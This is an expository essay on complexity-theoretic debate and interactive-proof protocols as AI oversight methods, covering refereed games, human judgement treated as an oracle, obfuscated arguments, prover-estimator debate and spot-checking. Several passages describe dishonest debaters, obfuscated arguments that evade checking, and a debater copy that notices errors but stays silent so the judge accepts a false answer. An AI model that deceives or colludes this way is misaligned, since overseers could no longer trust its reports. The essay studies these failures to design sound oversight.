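In a refereed game, a verifier exchanges messages with two provers of unlimited computing power, one arguing for yes and the other for no. Neither prover sees the verifier's conversation with the other. The prover with the correct answer follows the protocol, and the other may do anything. In an ordinary debate, as Demirci and colleagues point out, the judge watches without speaking. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the refereed setup to a learner who wants to assess an opaque model with the help of two competing provers.

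The sum-check method needs a round for each variable because the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. With two provers, the verifier can draw all its random numbers at the start and give each prover only part of the information. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, give a one-round protocol that builds on Feige and Kilian's. In outline, it works like this:

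1. The verifier draws a chain of curves through the points at which the polynomials take values. Each curve begins at a random point on the one before.
2. It sends alternate curves to Alice and Bob, all at once. Neither knows where on their own curves the other's begin.
3. For each curve, the prover who holds it sends back a polynomial that should give the correct values along it.
4. Wherever two curves meet, the verifier compares the values that the two replies imply.

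The provers conflict at the start of the chain, because one says yes and the other says no. Suppose they still conflict where one of Bob's curves begins. If Alice is honest, Bob's polynomial for that curve is wrong. He doesn't know where Alice's next curve begins, so his polynomial is almost certainly wrong there too, and the conflict continues. If the conflict disappears, Alice is almost certainly the liar. The same argument applies to Alice's curves with the names swapped. If the conflict lasts to the end of the chain, the verifier can check the last value on its own.

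This shortcut needs two provers who cannot communicate, because a single prover would hold all the curves and could see where they meet. Kol and Raz apply it to circuits, which are networks of logic gates. For a circuit of depth d, an earlier single-prover method takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to d. Two provers need only one round, but the messages grow in proportion to d. With r rounds, the messages grow only with the r-th root of d. For a depth of one million, that factor is 1,000,000 with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

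With polynomially many rounds, refereed games decide exactly the problems in EXP, the exponential-time class, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's protocol for EXP is based on arithmetization, and little is known about games with more than one round but fewer than polynomially many.

But the extra power probably does not come from the algebra. Feigenbaum describes an earlier result, proved with Daphne Koller and Peter Shor, that private games already decide exactly EXP when even the smallest difference in the probability of winning counts. Feige and Kilian proved that polynomially many rounds still reach EXP when the rules require a large gap. The algebraic methods of 1989 were used to prove the corresponding result for games against nature, which still reach PSPACE when a large gap is required.

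Private questioning seems essential for reaching EXP. Refereed games decide only PSPACE if the verifier has to reveal its coin flips, according to *Class Description*, an entry in a catalogue of complexity classes. Secrecy between the debaters is not enough either. In *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, Demirci and Say (2012) restate an older theorem that the class is still PSPACE when Bob can hide messages from Alice and the judge is silent, runs in polynomial time and has no coins.

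### Checking a debate by reading a few rounds

Algebra can also reduce how much of a debate the judge reads. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that, with the right debate format, a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by flipping about log n coins and reading a constant number of bits, however long the debate is. If the answer is yes and Alice plays well, she always wins. If the answer is no and Bob plays well, the judge wrongly favours Alice at most half the time, and repeating the check a few times reduces this error.

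The proof has two stages, and only the second uses algebra. In the first stage, the judge reads at most four whole rounds of a formula game. The players set the variables over many rounds, and a player who summarised the game at the end could misreport it, so in every round each player writes out a full record of their replies to everything the opponent has tried.

In the earlier three-move game, the formula is true, and Alice wins by choosing x = 1 and then setting z to the opposite of y. If Bob first says y = 0, she replies z = 1. If he later pretends that he said y = 1, she adds the reply z = 0 and keeps both lines of play in her record. But Bob's record may contain only one value for y after x = 1, because it has to describe a single strategy, so he must eventually contradict one of his two statements.

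The judge reads each player's final record. If both records are in the proper form, they have exactly one line of play in common. If this line sets every variable, the judge evaluates the formula. If the line stops early, someone has been stalling, so the judge picks one of Alice's earlier rounds at random and reads her record from that round and Bob's from his round just before it. An honest player's record only grows, so the judge checks that each earlier record is contained in the same player's final one. The judge also checks that Alice responded to Bob's latest move.

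A stalling player can extend the common line only so many times before completing it, so most rounds reveal the stalling. For a false formula with 100 variables and a debate of 2,003 rounds, the judge picks one of 1,000 of Alice's rounds at random, which takes about ten coin flips. The judge would be misled by at most 99 of those rounds, so the probability of error is below 10%.

Nothing in this stage involves a finite field. The coins only select a round to inspect, but they make a large difference to a judge who reads part of the debate. Condon and colleagues' results give these classes:

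| What the judge reads | Without coins | With about log n coins |
|---|---|---|
| The whole debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| A fixed number of rounds | Polynomial hierarchy | PSPACE |
| A fixed number of bits | P | PSPACE |

### From rounds to bits

A single round may contain thousands of bits, and changing one of them can change the winner. A judge who read only five random bits would almost always miss the change. In the second stage of the proof, the players therefore write their moves in an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different moves differ in many places.

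The code has two layers. First, the player finds a low-degree polynomial over a small finite field that matches the move, and lists its values at every point. Two different moves give different values at most of the points. Next, the player replaces each value with a list of parities, one for each selection of the value's bits. A parity records whether the selection contains an odd number of 1s. A three-bit value has eight selections, counting the empty one. The values 101 and 100 differ in only one bit, but their parities differ in four of the eight places.

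Encoding a move with parities alone would make the message far too long, because a 1,000-bit move has 2^1000 possible selections of bits. The polynomial turns the move into many values of a few bits each, so the full encoding has polynomial length.

Alice then adds one more round. About log n coin flips have only polynomially many outcomes, so for each outcome she can write out a proof that, with those flips, the judge from the first stage would have accepted. She writes these as probabilistically checkable proofs, a format that gives a checker who reads a constant number of randomly chosen bits a good chance of catching a false claim. Theorists had proved in 1992 that every problem in NP has proofs of this kind.

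Bob might spoil this by writing nonsense instead of a properly encoded move, so Alice can also win by proving that he did. Alice might misquote Bob, so she has to encode his moves again and prove that each bit matches what he wrote. For each of Bob's moves that it needs, the judge checks one of these bits at random.

The first stage had already reached all of PSPACE. The algebra reduces what the judge reads from a constant number of rounds to a constant number of bits.

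It also makes false claims fail by a wider margin. In an ordinary formula game with 400 brackets, Alice may be able to satisfy 399 of them even though the formula is false. Condon and colleagues use their theorem to translate any PSPACE problem into formulas where, if the answer is no, Bob can always keep at least a fixed fraction of the brackets false. Even closely estimating how many brackets Alice can guarantee to satisfy is therefore PSPACE-hard.

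### A debater who moves at random

In a later paper, the same four researchers proved that the judge still needs only about log n coins and a constant number of bits if Bob picks his moves at random. Bob's random choices don't count towards the judge's coins.

This format nominally has two debaters, but Bob moves at random instead of looking for the move that refutes Alice. If the judge reads the whole debate, it is an Arthur-Merlin game, so Condon and colleagues cite Shamir's theorem and the work of Lund and colleagues to explain why a random Bob is enough in that case.

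In the plain formula game, coin flips are a poor substitute for Bob's moves. The algebra reduces the amount of reading and also makes random moves likely to expose a false claim.

### Reading a few bits without coins

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, also count the bits that a judge reads, but their judge uses no randomness. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the fewest bits, counting both the input and the debate, that a judge must read to pick the right winner under optimal play. They prove that a problem has debate query complexity O(log n) exactly when it is in PSPACE/poly.

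The suffix "/poly" means that the machine receives advice, a string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The suffix appears in the theorem because debate query complexity treats each input length separately, and the judges for different lengths don't have to follow a common procedure. Advice can include facts that no algorithm could compute, so PSPACE/poly is larger than PSPACE.

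To prove that a judge can decide PSPACE/poly problems while reading so little, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate and write its judge as a circuit. After the debate, Alice states the value of every gate in that circuit. Bob then names one gate whose stated value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, its stated value and its two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this procedure cross-examination.

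Suppose a game on the formula (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z) ends with x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. The formula is false for these values, so Alice has to misstate the value of at least one gate to claim that she won. If she says that "x or y" is 1, Bob names that gate, and the judge sees that both inputs are 0. The circuit has seven gates, so naming one takes three bits, and the judge reads six bits in all. In a game this small, the judge would read fewer bits by reading the three variables directly. But in a circuit with a million gates, naming one takes 20 bits, and with cross-examination the judge reads only 23 in all.

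The converse starts with a judge who reads at most a × log n bits, for some constant a, choosing each one after seeing the last. There are at most n^a possible sequences of answers, so the judge could look in at most about n^a places. The debaters can skip every round that the judge could never read. A later move might have depended on a skipped one, but the honest player can imagine that the opponent played 0 there and continue with the winning strategy. The advice is a table of polynomial length that lists what the judge reads next after each sequence of answers. The result is a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

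This proof takes the PSPACE result from the 2018 debate theorem and uses no randomness or algebra. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch the halving argument.

Their logarithm can't be compared directly with Condon and colleagues' constant, because the two results count different bits. Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, and the judge may also read the whole input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count input bits as well, so for some problems a constant could never be enough. For example, whether an n-bit string contains an odd number of 1s depends on every bit. A judge who reads k bits can consult at most 2^k places across all possible debates, so needs to read at least log n bits for this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a judge who flips coins and errs up to a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

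Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is the minimum when every input bit matters, but the number their proof guarantees depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit for a million-bit input has n² gates, that number is 43.

Cross-examination relies on Bob to know where the error is, whereas Condon and colleagues' judge looks in random places.

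### Random challenges without algebra

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob use randomness but not polynomials. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, which are combined by an agreed rule, and says which of them are true. Bob either objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a sub-claim at random to debate next. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the one sub-claim that remains.

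For example, suppose a claim holds if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a lie. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could have decided the result, and Bob's chance could have been as low as one in 50.

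The quantity behind this is fractional block sensitivity, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Bob finds it by solving a linear program, which also gives the probability with which he should pick each sub-claim. Alice loses at once if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. With a limit of 4 and five levels, a false claim fails at least once in 4^5 = 1,024 debates on average, so about 4,700 debates catch it with 99% probability. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom of a five-level tree with 99 branches at each level would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

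Li and colleagues emphasise that Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, as he does in the 2018 proof, but Alice needs an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes. In the midpoint game, both halves of her claim must be true, which gives a sensitivity of 2. After 20 halvings, a random Bob may have only a one in 2^20 chance of catching her, or about one in a million, as before. This protocol therefore doesn't give an efficient way to settle every problem in PSPACE.

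Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because, on any particular question, no protocol that can only ask for human judgements, without inspecting how people make them, can do substantially better. In a tree with five levels and a sensitivity of at least 4 at every step, any such protocol needs at least 819 judgements to be right 90% of the time, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. They note that the proof of IP = PSPACE achieves much stronger results by inspecting how the computation works, but consider it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement.

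### Taking the polynomials away

Removing the polynomials from a protocol can show which mechanism it depends on. Without them, Condon and colleagues' judge can still decide all of PSPACE, but has to read whole rounds instead of a few bits. Feige and Kilian's provers would, as far as anyone knows, need a number of rounds that grows with the length of the question, instead of one. In both cases, alternation already gives PSPACE, and algebra reduces how much the judge reads or how many rounds the debate takes.

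If Bob's moves are random, removing the polynomials leaves a game against nature, whose gap can be too small for any judge to detect. Such a debate therefore depends on Shamir's theorem, even though it has two debaters.

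## Debates judged by people, treated as a black box

The judge in the 2018 theorem is an algorithm, so we can write it as a formula and turn that formula into a polynomial. We can ask a human judge whether a study has a serious flaw, but nobody can write down a formula that produces the answer. The debate theorem still holds with a human judge because its proof uses only the judge's verdict, but Shamir's theorem does not, because its proof needs the polynomial.

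### Human judgement as an oracle

When human judgement is treated as a black box, complexity theorists model it as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. It takes a question written in bits and returns yes or no in a single step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras use an oracle to represent human judgement and other outside information, such as search results or camera readings. The debaters can query it too, because a well-trained AI can predict much of what people would say. Only the judge's queries take up a real person's time, so only those count as human effort.

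A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Fortnow points out in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that a PSPACE machine, which has polynomial memory, can ask the oracle exponentially long questions if writing them doesn't count towards the memory limit. A polynomial-time judge can't, so the two models would differ merely because of question length. All questions here therefore have polynomial length.

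### Both proofs with an oracle inserted

Suppose a person answers four questions, each labelled by two bits, x and y:

| x | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes |

Alice claims that there is an x for which the answer is yes whatever y is. She plays x = 1, Bob plays either value of y, and the judge asks the person the resulting question, who answers yes. If she had played x = 0, Bob would have replied y = 1 and won. The proof that the player who is right can force a win works backwards from who wins at each ending, so it holds whether the judge determines the winner by evaluating a formula or by asking someone.

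The midpoint game also works when the machine consults the oracle at some of its steps. Alice names midpoints and Bob picks halves as before, and if the one step left at the end is an oracle query, the judge makes that query. Fortnow gives the matching result for quantified formulas that contain oracle terms. Deciding them is complete for PSPACE with that oracle, and the translation into such a formula doesn't need to consult the oracle. In the other direction, the depth-first search queries the oracle at the end of each line of play. So debate equals PSPACE with every oracle.

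Suppose a verifier checks Alice's claim by the sum-check method, working modulo 101, and draws x = 37 and y = 58. At the end it must compute the polynomial's value at those numbers. If it had a written formula, it could plug them in. But x and y are the bits of a question, so each must be 0 or 1, and the verifier can't ask a person about (37, 58).

The verifier could build a polynomial that matches the person's answers. For the table above, 1 − y + xy works, and its value at (37, 58) is 69. But building it takes all four answers. If the person had said no to the last question, the polynomial would have been 1 − y and the value 44. For 100-bit questions, the verifier would need all 2^100 answers, because changing any one of them changes the value at almost any random point. The prover could compute the value, but the verifier can't trust the prover's result, because the verifier relies on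 this final check to detect a lie.

Fortnow shows that nothing else is missing. If an oracle also supplies the values of such a polynomial, IP = PSPACE holds again.

### Oracles for which one prover is not enough

Theorists had ruled out a proof without the polynomials before Shamir proved his theorem. Sipser and Fortnow (1988) constructed an oracle for which some problem in co-NP has no interactive proof, in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. The protocols of December 1989 refuted the conjecture by using the formula itself, which an oracle doesn't provide.

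Chang, Chor and colleagues (*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, 1992) proved that one prover is not enough to reach PSPACE with almost every oracle. They pick each of the oracle's answers by flipping a coin, and ask whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of n-bit questions. A machine with little memory can settle this by asking every question in turn and using one bit to track whether the count of yes answers is odd.

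A verifier with a single prover can't. Suppose n = 100 and the verifier asks the oracle a million questions.

1. There are about 10^30 possible questions, so the verifier asks at least one of them with probability below one in 10^24.
2. Suppose the number of yes answers really is odd, and the prover convinces the verifier of this with probability above 2/3.
3. Now change the oracle's answer to that one question, which makes the number even. A prover that behaves exactly as before still succeeds almost as often, since the verifier hardly ever asks about the change.

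Soundness requires the verifier to accept a false claim at most 1/3 of the time, so it must be wrong with one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues pair up oracles in this way to show that any given verifier fails on at least a third of them at each large enough length. The probability that it never fails over infinitely many lengths is zero.

Two debaters can settle the same question by halving the list, as they did when counting primes. Alice now says only whether the number of yes answers in each half is odd. After 100 rounds, the judge has to ask the oracle just one question.

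Chang and colleagues also prove a version for co-NP. They divide part of the list of questions into blocks of n/2 and ask whether every block contains at least one no. If some block contains only yeses, Bob can name it in a single turn, and the judge can check this by asking the block's questions, of which there are 50 when n = 100. For almost every oracle, a single prover cannot prove that no such block exists.

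Chang and colleagues show that, relative to every oracle, single-prover games against nature, in which even the smallest difference in winning probability counts, still decide exactly PSPACE. So the single prover loses only the large gap in winning probability that the polynomials had supplied.

None of this casts doubt on IP = PSPACE, which is a theorem about problems without oracles. Fortnow warns specifically against using random oracles to infer anything about the ordinary world. Human judgement isn't random either, and a protocol could conceivably exploit some regularity in it. But the separations show that such a protocol would have to be designed around a specific regularity, so it couldn't work for every possible judge.

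Quantum computing provides a recent example. Shamir's theorem implies that every problem in BQP, the class of problems a quantum computer can solve efficiently, has an interactive proof. In *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026) construct an oracle for which this is false. Their problem asks whether one black-box function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can tell with a few queries. An ordinary verifier has almost the same average chance of accepting whether or not the functions are correlated, even with an all-powerful prover and polynomially many rounds. Aaronson and colleagues had shown that, with any oracle, several provers who cannot communicate with each other can prove every problem in BQP. Together, the two papers give the first oracle for which several provers can prove more than a single prover can.

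### The UK AI Security Institute's rule of thumb

Based on results like these, the UK AI Security Institute has proposed the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. People look like oracles because we can question them but can't treat them as circuits, let alone extend their judgement to a finite field.

The Institute doesn't define exactly what a "non-relativising result" is. It accepts that someone may find an application that breaks the rule, and thinks this could be good news, because methods that don't relativize are often stronger. It limits the rule to cases where something like a person does the verifying, and says other methods may work if a more capable verifier is available. It also says that relativizing isn't sufficient, because a shared oracle models the limits of human intuition but not the limits of what the AIs know.

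The Institute summarises what each class requires in a table, of which these are the main rows:

| Class | If the proof need not relativize | If the proof must relativize |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate with each other | Two competing provers who can be cross-examined |

NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. A yes answer has a witness that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. The provers in the middle column may all be trying to deceive the verifier. The right-hand column makes the much stronger assumption that the provers oppose each other and play optimally.

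Having two competing provers isn't enough to pass the test, since the algebra in Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol doesn't relativize.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination into debate in 2020. The judge and the debaters can question separate copies of either debater, and no copy knows what the others have heard or said. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also states that debate with cross-examination reaches the class NEXP.

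Cross-examination helps, for example, when a short program generates a formula with 2^100 variables. Alice claims that some choice of values satisfies the formula, but there are too many values for her to write down. In an ordinary debate, she could invent values to satisfy whichever bracket Bob names, such as (x or y or z), without keeping them consistent across brackets. With cross-examination, the judge asks one copy of Alice for x, another for y and a third for z. The copies are identical and none is told which bracket is in dispute, so they have to answer from a single fixed list of values. If no list satisfies the whole formula, hers must fail on some bracket, and an optimal Bob names it.

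### Writing out the computation

In the theorems for PSPACE and NEXP, an honest debater may need exponential time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* settles for a smaller class of problems so that honest debaters need only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge does much less work than either. The main protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the computation and writes down every step, including a prediction of each answer that the oracle would give.
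2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step. If the step is a question for a person, the judge asks it.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan includes excluding studies with clear flaws, which requires human judgement. Suppose there are 400 studies. Alice predicts what a person would say about each one. Bob makes his own predictions and then disputes one of hers, so a person has to assess only that study instead of all 400.

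The theorem for this protocol covers any computation of T steps whose questions to the oracle have length l. The honest debater needs time O(T log T), meaning at most proportional to T log T. The judge needs time O(l log T) and asks the oracle a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. The honest side always wins. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong given the entries it depends on, and Bob finds that step by running the computation himself.

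The paper counts this as debate with cross-examination because its definition of that term also lets the judge read selected parts of the debate. The earlier procedure in which Bob names a wrong gate works the same way.

A second theorem uses the midpoint game instead of cross-examination. The honest debater again needs time O(T log T) and the judge again asks the oracle a constant number of questions, but the judge needs time O(S log T), where S is the memory that the computation uses. In the best single-prover protocol that the paper cites for such computations, the verifier needs time proportional to about S². That protocol also relies on the theorem behind probabilistically checkable proofs, and the theorem fails with some oracles.

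Both protocols use only alternation. In the main one, Alice claims that a transcript exists in which every step is correct, and Bob picks the step to check. The judge doesn't flip coins or evaluate polynomials, so the theorems hold for any oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

Debate saves human effort but doesn't widen the range of problems, because a patient person could check the whole transcript without a debate. The same applies to the paper's extension, in which Alice first has to find a solution and then argue that it is correct. This extension handles the version of NP with an oracle, but not PSPACE.

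### When people disagree

Real judges are inconsistent. For example, three people in four might say that a study has a clear flaw. The paper therefore also considers an oracle that answers yes to each question with some fixed probability. Alice now has to predict probabilities, and small errors can add up. Suppose a computation outputs yes only if people say yes to 1,000 separate questions. Lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that the computation outputs yes from 100% to about 37%.

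The theorem therefore assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the computation is. If each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. In the example with 1,000 questions, K must be more than 600.

Each step of the computation then goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that this step produces a 1.
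2. The two debaters each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the step produces a 1. Otherwise it produces a 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that her probability is wrong.

If Alice states 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, their sum is 1.3. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the step produces a 1. As long as one debater chooses at random, the result is random and the other can't control it. If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks people the disputed question many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability. If Bob never stops it, the last bit decides the debate.

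The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. This gap exists because the debate theorem assumes that the computation itself gives the right answer more than 2/3 of the time, and the debate preserves most of that advantage. Shamir's theorem, by contrast, needs polynomials to create a gap. The coin flips imitate the variation in people's answers, and Bob still has to find the error himself. A person could answer every question the judge asks.

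The number of questions is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but with the constants in the paper, the judge must ask roughly 20 million questions even when K = 1. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also checked a version of the theorem, with different constants, in the proof assistant Lean. They leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

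### Obfuscated arguments

Honest debaters may still be unable to produce the full transcript. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that has learned shortcuts, so its own reasoning is short but a version that people can judge is far too long to write out. The post models the shortcuts as a second oracle, which can also answer "I don't know". Suppose the AI reasons in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. The debaters could try to save work by recursion, where Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one. This takes about 2,000 steps instead of a million.

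Recursion can fail, however, because Alice can choose steps that neither debater knows how to check. Both then know that one of her claims is false, but neither can tell which. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that this is false. She then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. To find the false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, and no polynomial-time method for doing so is known. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. The problem also emerged in practice, in Barnes's earlier experiments with debate.

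In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's sub-claims instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim to debate further and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. At the last level, human judgement settles the dispute. Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each part is 90% likely to be true and that it is certain one of them is false. Alice can't point to a clear mistake in these estimates, so she gains little by obfuscating.

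The proof relies on indistinguishability, in the sense that for any strategy of Alice's, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can give probabilities that she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. An honest Alice must know the answers to her own sub-claims, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims are unlikely to change the conclusion. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability after three of the authors found an error in the main theorem. The protocol samples from Bob's probabilities but never turns human judgement into a polynomial, so it doesn't depend on Shamir's theorem.

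It doesn't establish the full PSPACE claim either. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks with every level of the argument, and faster for less stable arguments. In the midpoint game, 20 halvings reduce it to about one part in two million. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each round. Li and colleagues' sampling protocol covers the same class of stable problems with a stronger guarantee. It holds for each question and not just on average, and Bob can follow one fixed procedure whatever Alice's strategy is.

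## Protocols that question a single AI

A judge can accept a false answer even when both debaters follow the rules. Suppose two copies of the same model, Alice and Bob, review 400 studies on caffeine and learning, and the right answer is yes if a careful reader would find a benefit in more than 200 of them. The true number is 160. Both copies misread a statistical method used in 60 of the other studies, so both count 220. Alice answers yes and predicts what a person would say about each study. Bob can win only by naming a wrong prediction, but his predictions match hers, so he disputes nothing. The judge accepts the answer without anyone checking the 60 studies. The outcome would be the same if Bob noticed the errors and kept quiet.

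Soundness limits the chance that an interactive proof accepts a false claim. The limit holds for every possible prover, including one that sincerely believes the claim, so it doesn't depend on what anyone notices or wants. In this example, a person who read 20 randomly chosen studies out of the 400 would have less than a 4% chance of missing all 60 misread ones.

### Can training supply the opponent?

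Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI.

Supporters of debate reply that the game itself creates the incentive, since Bob gives up a chance to win if he sees an error and stays silent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says debate's central assumption is that telling the truth is easier than lying, and argues that if this holds, the game should reward true and useful statements. It leaves open whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

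This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a silent Bob, provided training works as intended. Irving and colleagues warn that unstable training might produce agents that learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest opponent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims that a developer would have to defend, the first being that training has reached an approximate equilibrium.

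The reply is much weaker against the shared misreading, because training can reward Bob for exposing an error only if one of the copies finds it.

### What one prover cannot do

Doubly-efficient debate requires asking a person only a constant number of questions, however long the computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that a single prover with no opponent cannot match this in general. With a random oracle, for some computations of t steps, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle cannot grow more slowly than t. This holds even with extra rounds of interaction and even if a cheating prover is assumed to have limited computing power.

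The caffeine review shows the difficulty if we instead ask whether an odd number of studies showed a benefit. One wrong answer out of 400 would reverse the result. Checking 20 answers at random would miss the error 95% of the time, but a competent Bob would identify it immediately.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem. Their protocols work either when the computation tolerates a small share of wrong answers or when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial.

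### Spot-checking

A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. In the original caffeine question, the true count is 160, so at least 41 answers must change to push the count above 200. Changing any 40 answers (10% of the total) doesn't change the result, so ε is 0.1 for these studies.

The basic idea of spot-checking needs no algebra:

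1. The AI sends a list of every question that the computation asks a person, with the answer it says the person would give.
2. The verifier runs the rest of the computation using those answers, and rejects if it doesn't lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier flips coins to choose 2/ε entries, which is 20 here, and puts those questions to a person.
4. It accepts if the person agrees with every answer.

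If the claimed result is false, more than 10% of the listed answers must be wrong, because otherwise robustness would have kept the result correct. Twenty random checks then miss every wrong answer at most about 12% of the time, and 40 checks less than 2%. These bounds hold whether the AI lied or made a mistake.

This saves human effort, but the verifier still has to read the whole list and redo the ordinary part of the computation. Chen and colleagues remove most of that work. In their fastest protocol for robust computations, the AI sends a short fingerprint instead of the list. It makes the fingerprint with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same string. The AI hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string is left. With 400 entries, this takes nine levels of pairing.

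The AI next uses a 1992 protocol by Joe Kilian to prove that it knows a list that has this fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. The verifier chooses its random entries only after this proof. The AI then reveals those entries along with the hashes that connect them to the fingerprint, so it cannot change an answer after learning which ones the verifier will check.

Kilian's protocol builds on probabilistically checkable proofs, which rely on polynomials. These polynomials encode only the ordinary steps of the computation, with the person's answers supplied as data. The protocol therefore doesn't require evaluating the person's judgement at a point of a finite field, which is the step that stops Shamir's proof from working with human judgement.

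The fingerprint is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against any prover. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would justify the claim.

Later questions may depend on earlier answers. For instance, the review might ask about a study's results only after a person has found no flaw in its methods. The AI could then switch between many slightly different lists of early answers, all close to the true one, to suit the verifier's challenges. To prevent this, the AI first sends a checksum for each layer of questions. Any two different lists close to the true one have different checksums, so the AI has to stick to one list.

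Chen and colleagues compare their protocols in a table, summarised here. D is the depth of the computation, d is the number of layers of questions and n is the length of the input. The first two protocols have error at most 2^−σ. The counts leave out constant factors and some logarithms.

| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with one layer of questions | σ/ε | D | Any prover |
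| Robust, with d layers | σd/ε | dD | Any prover |
| Robust, with a fingerprint | 1/ε | Constant | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | log n | Polynomial-time provers |

In the first two protocols, the verifier's running time includes a term proportional to the product of ε, the number of questions and the depth. If ε stays at 10%, this term grows with the size of the computation, so these protocols save much more human time than machine time.

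### How reasonable is robustness?

Robustness replaces the truthful opponent. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. They also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority view.

This leaves out one of the paper's own examples, training a model to write a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and one is bad. A single answer decides whether the contract passes, so the computation is not robust. Asking 101 people about each clause barely helps, because changing 51 of the 101,000 answers is still enough to hide the bad clause. That makes ε about 0.05% and 2/ε about 4,000 questions, four times as many as asking one person about every clause. In a debate, Bob would only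 need to name the bad clause.

Spot-checking is much better suited to questions about proportions and averages. For example, a score for the proportion of sound clauses could be robust even though the verdict that all of them are sound is not. Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks meet their assumption to future work.

The verifier also has to know that the assumption holds for the particular question. If 199 studies in the caffeine review showed a benefit, two false answers could change the result, and 20 checks would probably miss both.

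### Oracles that are polynomials

The other protocol works for any polynomial-time computation but requires the oracle's answers to come from a low-degree polynomial O over a finite field. The verifier must be able to query O at any point of the field.

The AI constructs a polynomial G whose values G(1), G(2) and so on are the questions in order. It also constructs a polynomial F, which lists the answers and should equal O(G(z)) at every point z. It sends a fingerprint of each polynomial, then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier draws a random point u. The AI reveals G(u) and F(u) with a proof that they match the fingerprints, and the verifier asks the oracle for O(G(u)).

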